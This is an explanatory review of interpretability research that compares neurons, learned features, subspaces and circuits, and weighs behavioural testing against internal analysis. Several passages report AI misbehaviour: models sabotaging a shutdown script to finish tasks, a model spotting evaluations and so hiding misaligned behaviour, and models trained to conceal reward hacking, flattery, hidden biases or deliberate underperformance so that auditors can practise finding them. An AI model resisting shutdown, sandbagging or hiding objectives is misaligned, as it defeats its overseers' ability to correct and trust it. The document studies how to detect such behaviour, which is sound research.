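# Choosing the unit of analysis in neural network interpretability: behaviour, neurons, features, subspaces and circuits

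## Units of analysis and the measures used to compare them

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, computes its output from its input using billions of numbers called parameters, which are set automatically during training. Its builders cannot look at those numbers and see why the model gave a particular answer. In behavioural analysis, researchers study only the model's answers, while in component analysis they examine its parts, usually by changing them and observing the output.

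Researchers who analyse a network's components must choose what counts as a component. The unit of analysis is the kind of object a finding concerns, such as a whole layer, a single neuron or a weighted mixture of neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this unit a mediator, a term from causal statistics for whatever lies between a cause and its effect.

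*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) illustrates why the choice of unit matters by comparing interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. An engineer can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, so the engineer must first divide the computer's memory into variables. A network's parameters are like the instructions, and its activations, the numbers it computes on a given input, are like the memory. Programs usually keep one thing in each byte, but a network's activations can be divided in several ways, and the most obvious way isn't guaranteed to be right.

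### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of d numbers, for each token's position. At the start that vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer then adds something to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its work as two additions:

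h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to that point, so a researcher can ask what any one block contributed.

The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a head can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the later position where the model must choose a verb.

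The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer vector (1.5 to 4 times as long in typical models, according to Mueller and colleagues), applies a nonlinear function to each number in that vector, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length d. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

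A "neuron" is one coordinate of an activation vector, but the word can refer to coordinates of different vectors. The vector may be the long one inside an MLP block, after the nonlinearity, the shorter one that a block outputs, or the residual stream itself. Mueller and colleagues use the word for all of these and warn that neurons in different places often encode different kinds of information. A claim about neurons is therefore incomplete without their location.

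Some units do not appear in the architecture diagram at all:

- A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2. Its value on a given input is a single number.
- A subspace is the space that one or more directions span. Some concepts need more than one direction: Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two.
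- A feature, in the narrow sense that the work on sparse autoencoders gave the word, is one entry in a large dictionary that a small extra network learns from a model's activations. The extra network learns without labels, by rebuilding each activation vector from a few entries at a time, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each entry stands for.
- A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the connections between them, that researchers credit with a given behaviour. Its nodes can be heads, neurons, features or whole blocks, and it inherits the faults of whichever unit its authors chose.

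Papers define "feature" differently, so those that seem to disagree about features may be discussing different objects. Barez and colleagues call any geometric structure in activation space a feature if it predicts a concept and has a causal role in that concept's expression. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call any subspace a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

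### Neuron axes and other directions

Neurons and sets of neurons are basis-aligned, meaning they follow the coordinate axes in which the model stores its numbers. Mueller and colleagues also class attention heads as basis-aligned because a researcher can list them, like neurons, from the architecture without training anything. An arbitrary direction is defined by weights (0.6 and 0.8 above) that are not stored in the model. A researcher must find these weights among infinitely many possibilities, usually by training a classifier or an autoencoder on the activations.

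In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes a privileged basis if the architecture sets them apart from other directions. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, because any invertible linear transformation of them can be undone in the next weights. The model would behave identically, even though each coordinate would mean something else. Inside an MLP block, the neuron axes are privileged because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and would give different results after, say, a rotation. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to align with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

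*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks with unusual activation functions that privilege directions other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered only around the privileged directions. This supports the idea that the nonlinear function causes activations to align with particular directions.

The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates, and researchers have generally regarded its axes as arbitrary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searches for meaningful neurons only in MLP activations for this reason, though it allows for "optimization quirks". *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why separately trained networks converge, and similarly concludes that the attention and MLP branches have privileged axes but the residual stream does not.

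De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used 12 models from six families to test the standard view that residual-stream axes are arbitrary. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models and matched each residual-stream coordinate in one model to the best-correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation again on sentences held out from the matching. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's coordinates, which preserves every distance between activation vectors. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not lower the correlation, but the average fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they could find scored far higher than the native axes.

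Most of this preference seems to come from training. In a smaller set of models that de Varda and colleagues followed from random initialisation, the gap between native and rotated axes grew from 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, to 0.014. They suggest that Adam, the usual training algorithm, may be responsible because it scales each weight's update separately. The standard view of the residual stream is therefore slightly wrong, since a coordinate there carries a bit more meaning than a random direction, though it is far from representing a concept. The experiment does not show how well neurons inside MLP blocks do, and the case for studying single neurons is much stronger there.

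### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even where the basis is privileged, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A researcher who sees it fire cannot tell which of the three is present, and cannot change it without affecting all of them.

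A space with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose the model represents concept A along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and concept B along (0.8, −0.6). When only A is present, at strength 1, neuron 1 has the value 0.6 and neuron 2 the value 0.8. When only B is present, the values are 0.8 and −0.6. Both neurons respond to both concepts. (A neuron after ReLU could not be negative, so think of the residual stream or a block's output.)

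To read off how much of a concept is present, multiply each neuron's value by the matching weight and add. With only A present:

A reading: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

B reading: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

Now suppose a researcher wants more of A and raises neuron 1 from 0.6 to 0.8:

A reading: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.12

B reading: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.16

The A reading has gone up by 0.12, but the B reading has gone up by 0.16, though nothing in the input had to do with B. Switching neuron 1 off lowers the A reading only to 0.64 and moves the B reading to −0.48. Projecting onto A's direction isolates A, which no single neuron does, and moving along that direction changes A without changing B. Adding 0.12 × (0.6, 0.8) gives neuron values of 0.672 and 0.896, with an A reading of 1.12 and a B reading of exactly 0.

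This space represents two concepts in two dimensions, at right angles, so changing the axes would give each concept its own neuron. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues define superposition using the matrix W, whose columns are the concept directions. Superposition occurs when WᵀW is not invertible, which is always the case when W has more columns than rows. If the example had a third concept C along (1, 0), then C alone would produce a reading of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, although neither is present. Projection would no longer completely isolate any concept, and rotating the axes would not fix this.

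Training can lead a network to store more concepts than it has dimensions because concepts that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out some of the interference that remains. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often the concepts occurred. When all were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have far more room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

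Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but their presence does not prove it. Concepts A and B above produce them without superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that they can arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept. If polysemantic neurons came only from concepts being misaligned with the neuron axes, a suitable rotation would separate the concepts, but if superposition is the cause, researchers need a dictionary with more entries than the model has neurons, which sparse autoencoders provide.

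### Interventions and the indirect effect

To find out whether a unit matters to a behaviour, researchers intervene on it. An intervention sets an internal value to something it would not have been on that input and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The researcher then compares some measure of the output, m, with and without the change. The difference is the unit's indirect effect:

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

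Here x is the input, V is the unit, v is its natural value and v′ is the value substituted for it. The word "do" marks a value the experimenter imposed.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the indirect effect with subject–verb agreement. After "The key", a model should prefer "is" to "are", so let m be the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Suppose m is 0.70 on a normal run. The researcher runs the model on "The keys", records the value of one neuron, and gives that neuron the same value in a second run on "The key". If m falls to 0.25, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. Some papers and diagrams subtract in the opposite order, so readers comparing results need to check the sign.

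In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to individual neurons and attention heads to study gender bias. They found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network, and many later studies followed their approach. The total effect is measured by changing the input itself, so it does not show which units are responsible.

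The result depends heavily on where the substitute v′ comes from. A zero ablation sets the unit to 0, but a neuron's usual value may be far from 0, in which case the model runs on values that never occurred in training. A mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs, which keeps the value plausible while removing whatever was specific to this input. Both remove everything the unit carries, relevant or not. For instance, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make the model worse at choosing "is" after "The dog", even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

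A counterfactual input gives a narrower test. The substitute value comes from running the model on a second text that differs from the first in one respect, as "The keys" differs from "The key". Only units sensitive to that difference will show an effect. However, somebody must write the matched pairs, and the test will miss units that contribute to the behaviour in other ways. Two studies of the same heads can therefore find different ones important if they use different substitutes, without either study being wrong. Many authors use "ablation" only for zero and mean substitution, and call the use of a second input "patching" or an "interchange intervention".

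A large effect does not establish what a unit is for. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusing harmful requests. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak.

### Five criteria

An indirect effect measures influence, and influence alone is a poor guide to which unit to choose. The output of a whole layer shows why. Replace it at every position with its value on another input, and the model will produce exactly the answer it gives to that other input, since everything later in the computation depends on what the layer passes on. The effect is as large as it could be, and the researcher has learned nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore judge units by several standards at once:

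- Faithfulness is how closely the unit, or the explanation built on it, matches what the original network computes.
- Sparsity is how little of the network the explanation uses.
- Selectivity is the degree to which the unit carries the phenomenon of interest and little else.
- Generality is the breadth of inputs over which the finding holds, including inputs unlike those on which the researcher found it.
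- Human understandability is whether people can make sense of the unit.

A unit can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. A neuron is faithful because it is part of the model, and it is as sparse as a unit can be, but a polysemantic neuron is neither selective nor understandable. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is usually easier to understand, but it comes from a separate training process and may not match anything the model uses. Concept alignment, which is how well a unit fits a concept in a researcher's head, is separate from how well the unit fits the model's computation.

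Researchers also measure some properties more often than others. Faithfulness scores are common, though not standardised. Mueller and colleagues report that researchers rarely test generality, because doing so takes carefully chosen unfamiliar examples. They also report that researchers seldom measure selectivity, assuming without testing it that a faithful and sparse explanation will also be selective. Barez and colleagues call selectivity "specificity" and propose calculating it by dividing the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If the readings in the two-neuron example are treated as behaviours, with A as the target, raising neuron 1 scores 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43, while moving along A's direction scores 1. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring understandability by asking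 people to predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation and taking the difference in accuracy.

Barez and colleagues instead use five criteria: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Stability, meaning whether a finding survives a new random seed or a rewording of the input, is an important omission from the other list. Learned directions, unlike neurons and heads, may change when a researcher repeats the search.

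### Which unit for which goal

Mueller and colleagues sort the units into families by how finely they divide the network. Whole layers and blocks are few, so searching them takes little compute, but each mixes a lot of information. Neurons, sets of neurons and attention heads are finer and can still be listed, though they are often hard to interpret. Directions and subspaces that don't align with the neuron axes can be even finer and more selective, but finding them takes extra training and they may not be faithful. The last family, which has been little studied, covers concepts that no linear combination captures, such as information a model stores in the length of a vector.

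No family is best on every criterion, so Mueller and colleagues distinguish three research goals and suggest a starting point for each.

| Goal | What matters most | Suggested unit | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a behaviour with no prior theory | All five criteria | Directions off the neuron axes, such as sparse autoencoder features | Learning without labels |
| Testing a hypothesis about how the model works | Whether interventions change the output as the hypothesis predicts; understandability counts for less | Subspaces of several dimensions, off the neuron axes | Training on matched pairs of inputs |
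| Locating a behaviour, or editing it | Success at the task, then sparsity and generality | Neurons, heads or whole layers | Trying each candidate in turn |

Mueller and colleagues consider a model that answers multiple-choice questions. A company that wants to know when the model will fail, and has no theory of how it works, should begin with learned features, which may reveal a mechanism nobody expected. An engineer who wants to correct particular wrong answers should search blocks or whole layers for the source of the errors and edit there. A scientist who asks whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept should write pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness and look for a subspace that encodes the difference. Single neurons and heads are not the first choice in any of these cases. They reserve those units mostly for small models on artificial tasks, and for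 situations where a researcher cannot train a good autoencoder.

They offer this advice as hypotheses based on recent evidence, and any part of it could be wrong. The preference for learned features in explanation assumes that these give a more faithful account with fewer parts than neurons do, as Marks and colleagues (2025) found. But according to de Varda and colleagues' summary, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. If that holds widely, the main reason for the extra work of using an autoencoder is that its features are easier to understand.

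The advice on testing hypotheses assumes that a trained subspace reveals a variable the model already had. Mueller and colleagues concede that the training could instead learn the concept, in which case a successful test would be weak evidence about the model. The advice on editing assumes that the place where an intervention has the largest effect is a good place to edit the model, but Hase and colleagues (2023) found that this is not always true.

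## Deciding whether behaviour alone can answer the question

Before choosing a unit inside the network, a researcher should check whether the question needs one. Many questions concern only what a model does, such as how often it does something, under which conditions, and whether a change to the prompt stops it. A researcher can answer these by running the model enough times, without examining its activations. Questions about how the model reached its answer are harder to settle this way, because two mechanisms can give the same answer, sometimes on every input tested.

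### What inputs and outputs can settle

Work on shutdown resistance shows how much behavioural analysis can establish. Palisade Research placed models in a simulated computer environment, gave them maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script to finish the problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The rate of resistance varied widely between models and depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Oddly, they obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

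Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a search for a prompt change that would make Gemini 2.5 Pro comply with shutdown. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately made the call that would shut it down. It complied in 7% of episodes when the prompt gave no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt said in advance that it must comply. In the other 16%, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or save its work. The team therefore rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority over every other instruction, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

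The experiment shows that unclear priorities drove the resistance in this environment, but it does not fully settle the model's reasons. A commenter on the post objected that a model might work out that avoiding shutdown helps with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order, in which case the clarified prompt would also produce 100% compliance. A member of the team replied that instruction-following and the immediate need to finish the maths were enough to explain the results, but agreed that the results did not rule out a more general drive.

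*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to run searches of this kind, at a cost of about one or two dollars per investigation. One AI model flags surprising behaviour in another's responses, then tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, but it is no evidence about how the network processes them, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that it is.

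### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a model refuses to write a threatening letter to the user's Muslim neighbour. It may have refused because it represents the request as harmful, or because the request mentions a demographic group. A researcher can separate these explanations with four prompts that independently vary whether the request is harmful and whether it mentions a demographic group.

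| Request | Prediction if harm causes refusal | Prediction if mentioning a group causes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A threatening letter to my neighbour | Refuses | Complies |
| A threatening letter to my Muslim neighbour | Refuses | Refuses |
| A birthday card for my neighbour | Complies | Complies |
| A birthday card for my Muslim neighbour | Complies | Refuses |

The predictions differ only for the plain threat and the card to the Muslim neighbour. A test set with thousands of threats against groups and thousands of harmless requests that mention nobody would not distinguish the two explanations. By testing the two kinds of prompt for which the predictions differ, in many wordings and with many groups, the researcher can also detect whether both factors matter. If the model refuses nearly every threat and 30% of the cards that mention a group, its behaviour alone is enough to show that they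 do.

Researchers cannot always write prompts that change one factor without changing another. For example, removing the group from a request to use a slur usually removes the harm too. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which a researcher can tell apart only in cases where one changes without the other. Researchers may also not think to try some prompts, such as one containing a trigger phrase that makes the model behave differently.

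The question is harder to answer if the model does refuse some of the birthday cards. Mentioning a group may cause refusal by raising the model's internal estimate of harm, or it may do so by a separate route. These two mechanisms can produce the same refusals on every possible prompt, so testing more prompts won't distinguish them. (Researchers have shown, by proof and by experiment, that several mechanisms can fit one behaviour.) To separate them, a researcher could run the card that mentions a group while holding the harm representation at the value it had for the plain card. If the refusals stop, the mention was acting through the harm representation, and if they continue, there is another route. The difference matters to an engineer because correcting the model's estimate of harm would fix the refusals only in the first case. But the test requires someone to have already found the harm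 representation.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into three kinds, following the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association means that two things tend to occur together. For refusal y and the activations h at some layer, it says:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A researcher can support a claim of correlation with observations alone, such as a set of prompts labelled by whether the model refused. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may play no part in producing the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the refusal and this layer's activations. Behavioural records have the same weakness. If refusals are more common in a company's logs for prompts that mention a religion, the reason may be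 that those prompts are more often hostile.

A claim about an intervention needs an experiment to support it. The claim compares the baseline chance of refusal, p(y), with the chance of refusal when the experimenter sets the activations to h̃, p(y | do(h := h̃)). Changing "my neighbour" to "my Muslim neighbour" in the prompt is also an intervention, so behavioural analysis can establish causes as well as correlations, although the causes it finds are properties of the prompt.

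A counterfactual claim is about one case that has already happened. For example, a researcher might claim that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak worked. The researcher tests this by running the same prompt again with only that change. If the model's words are sampled partly at random, the researcher must also repeat the same random choices, or the difference may be due to chance. The result applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires an explanation of how the model's parts produce the output.

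Joshi and colleagues find that papers often claim more than their evidence supports. For example, a paper may show that a written description predicts when a learned feature will activate, which is an association, and then present the description as the feature's meaning. Such descriptions can score well even when the structure they describe is random.

### Component analysis also depends on behaviour

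Researchers who look inside the model still need to measure its behaviour. Every indirect effect depends on the output measure m, and the choice of m helps define what the researcher is explaining. If m is the probability that a reply opens with an apology, the researcher will find units that affect openings, and a friendly but useless reply will count as compliance. Different units may have the largest effects if m is instead a judge's rating of how helpful the whole reply is.

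The choice of contrast inputs matters as much. If a researcher patches activations from the plain birthday card into the run on the plain threat, the units with large effects will be those sensitive to hostile content. Patching from the plain card into the card for the Muslim neighbour will instead pick out units sensitive to the mention of a group. The researcher could report either set as "the refusal circuit". For a related reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the division between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading. Philosophers of science have long held that scientists need behavioural data to form even a first sketch of a mechanism.

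### Friedman and Duede's case for behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that findings about internals are too fragile to guide decisions about when to trust or deploy a model. They want severe behavioural tests in many different settings, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail. They mainly criticise the search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside a model, a project that Chalmers set out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

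Researchers in this area list the properties a belief should have: it is usually accurate, fits with other beliefs, works the same way across topics, and guides what the system does. They then look for an internal state with those properties, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers have repeatedly had to revise these findings. An early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Later researchers reported a truth direction that generalised better, and others then argued for two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated.

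Friedman and Duede's deeper worry is that even a reliable probe would not rule out that the model accepts a claim without believing it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story. Like belief, acceptance guides action, covers many subjects and is fairly coherent, so it would pass most of the tests for belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays constant across contexts. Friedman and Duede therefore propose varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation, and observing what it does.

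Friedman and Duede cite a 2017 neuroscience article by Krakauer and colleagues in support. Scientists studying weakly electric fish had been applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals, and applying those revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. In this example, behaviour guided the study of the internals without replacing it. Friedman and Duede accept this, and say that mechanistic work is worth pursuing, though it will not be the largest part of the explanation.

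The best reply is that behavioural tests are fragile too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. More varied tests might have helped, but only if the model failed to recognise those as well. The problem of belief and acceptance doesn't count against probes in principle either, since a researcher could vary the stakes and read the probe at the same time. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that designing a dataset to do this is a research task in itself.

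Still, their complaint about present methods is fair. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) defends interpretability by arguing that benchmarks show what models do but not how or why. Yet it rates four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and finds that none is at once falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against mechanistic work

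Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. An explanation that a person could hold in mind would have to compress terabytes of weights into perhaps a paragraph. They suggest that if this were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model. Compression would also discard the rare cases, where dangers often occur.

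They also list disappointing results. Saliency maps, meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's decision, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. Researchers spent months finding the components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind cut back its work on them.

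Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. This is component analysis with a direction or subspace as its unit. They therefore argue against using neurons and circuits as units, and against trying to explain a whole model from the bottom up, but they give no reason to study behaviour alone.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the complexity argument by noting that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. Potts also disputes criticism of the field's track record. A method for attributing a network's decisions helped its inventors find a better image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated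 patterns led to better designs for other kinds of language model. The compression argument is also weaker when the aim is modest. Explaining why a model refuses certain birthday cards does not require a summary of everything the model knows, though the explanation may well miss rare cases.

Potts concedes, however, that safety gains so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

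### Searching for planted behaviours

Auditing experiments compare tools directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it with different tools. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model trained to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) and to conceal it. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to rank tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test, so later studies mostly used AI investigators.

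Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right.

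| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
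| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, and they worked because a second model wrote varied prompts. Tools that use internals helped on the easiest targets. On models trained with documents and the weaker of the two methods for preventing confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

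Individual cases varied more than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but having the model write user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs, because the imagined users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

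Sometimes the agent failed to use good internal evidence. For a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The success rates therefore reflect how well the investigator used a tool as well as the information the tool provided.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking with models that concealed a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. When the investigator asked about the secret directly, methods that gave the model the start of a reply or user message to continue succeeded over 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Internal tools beat the baseline by less in those two settings. They included the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's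 activations into the words they favour. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it, so the activations may not contain the secret during a refusal. No method did well on direct questions about the secret word.

These comparisons have a weakness that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call the elicitation confounder. If a model will reveal its behaviour under the right prompting, an internal tool may seem to help merely because it prompted the model better. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as "yes if oversight is low and logging is off". Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An investigator saw 10 decisions and had to predict others. The most that a tool's output W can add to the best possible accuracy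 has a limit:

gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the record of past decisions, V is the model's explanation, and I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond D, V and X. If the explanation reveals the rule, I is close to zero, and tools that examine the model's internals can add almost nothing to a prediction of Y.

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model did at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or missing, methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores tracked which fields the rule used, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in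 the text.

Access to a model's behaviour and access to its internals can both fail against a determined opponent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three normal models, largely because it trusted transcripts and prompting. Probes flagged one underperformer on many tests, but they also raised false alarms over harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the first team had planted. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, the second team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both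 underperformers, though it sometimes improved normal models too. Taylor and colleagues considered this the most effective detection method the team tried.

Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. In audits of 163 models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that how well the biases were planted predicted how much both kinds of tool would reveal. Karvonen and colleagues studied natural behaviours instead. They gave an AI investigator a transcript of one, such as the misread function, and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The investigator did no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in plain language than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, which showed an association but not whether one caused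 the other. The plain-language descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the investigator patch or steer, so their result doesn't count against interventions.

### Trying simple methods first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team learned from experience to start with the simplest method that might work and move to a more complicated one only when that fails. Simple methods include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and some that use its internals, such as probes and single steering directions. Barez and colleagues also say that simpler methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis.

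The team's main reason is speed, since a method that takes an hour to try gives more insight for the effort than one that takes a month. They also no longer think that access to internals makes a study more rigorous. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, and they think rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis and combining several sources. In the shutdown study, they read the model's reasoning, changed the prompt and stopped there, because these simple methods had worked and applying complex internal methods to a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been expensive.

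Starting with simple methods is not always best. Sparse autoencoders can suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test, and internal methods are useful when realistic test prompts are very hard to write, as with models that can detect when they are being tested. What counts as simple also depends on what is already available, so a team that has a trained dictionary of features should use it early.

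The rule works only if the researcher has decided what would count as an answer. For the model that refuses some birthday card requests, the four prompts are enough to show that mentioning a group affects whether the model refuses, and how often, and to check whether a new system prompt fixes the problem. A researcher who needs to know whether the mention causes refusals through the model's representation of harm has to find that representation first.

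## Locating a behaviour in layers, attention heads and neurons

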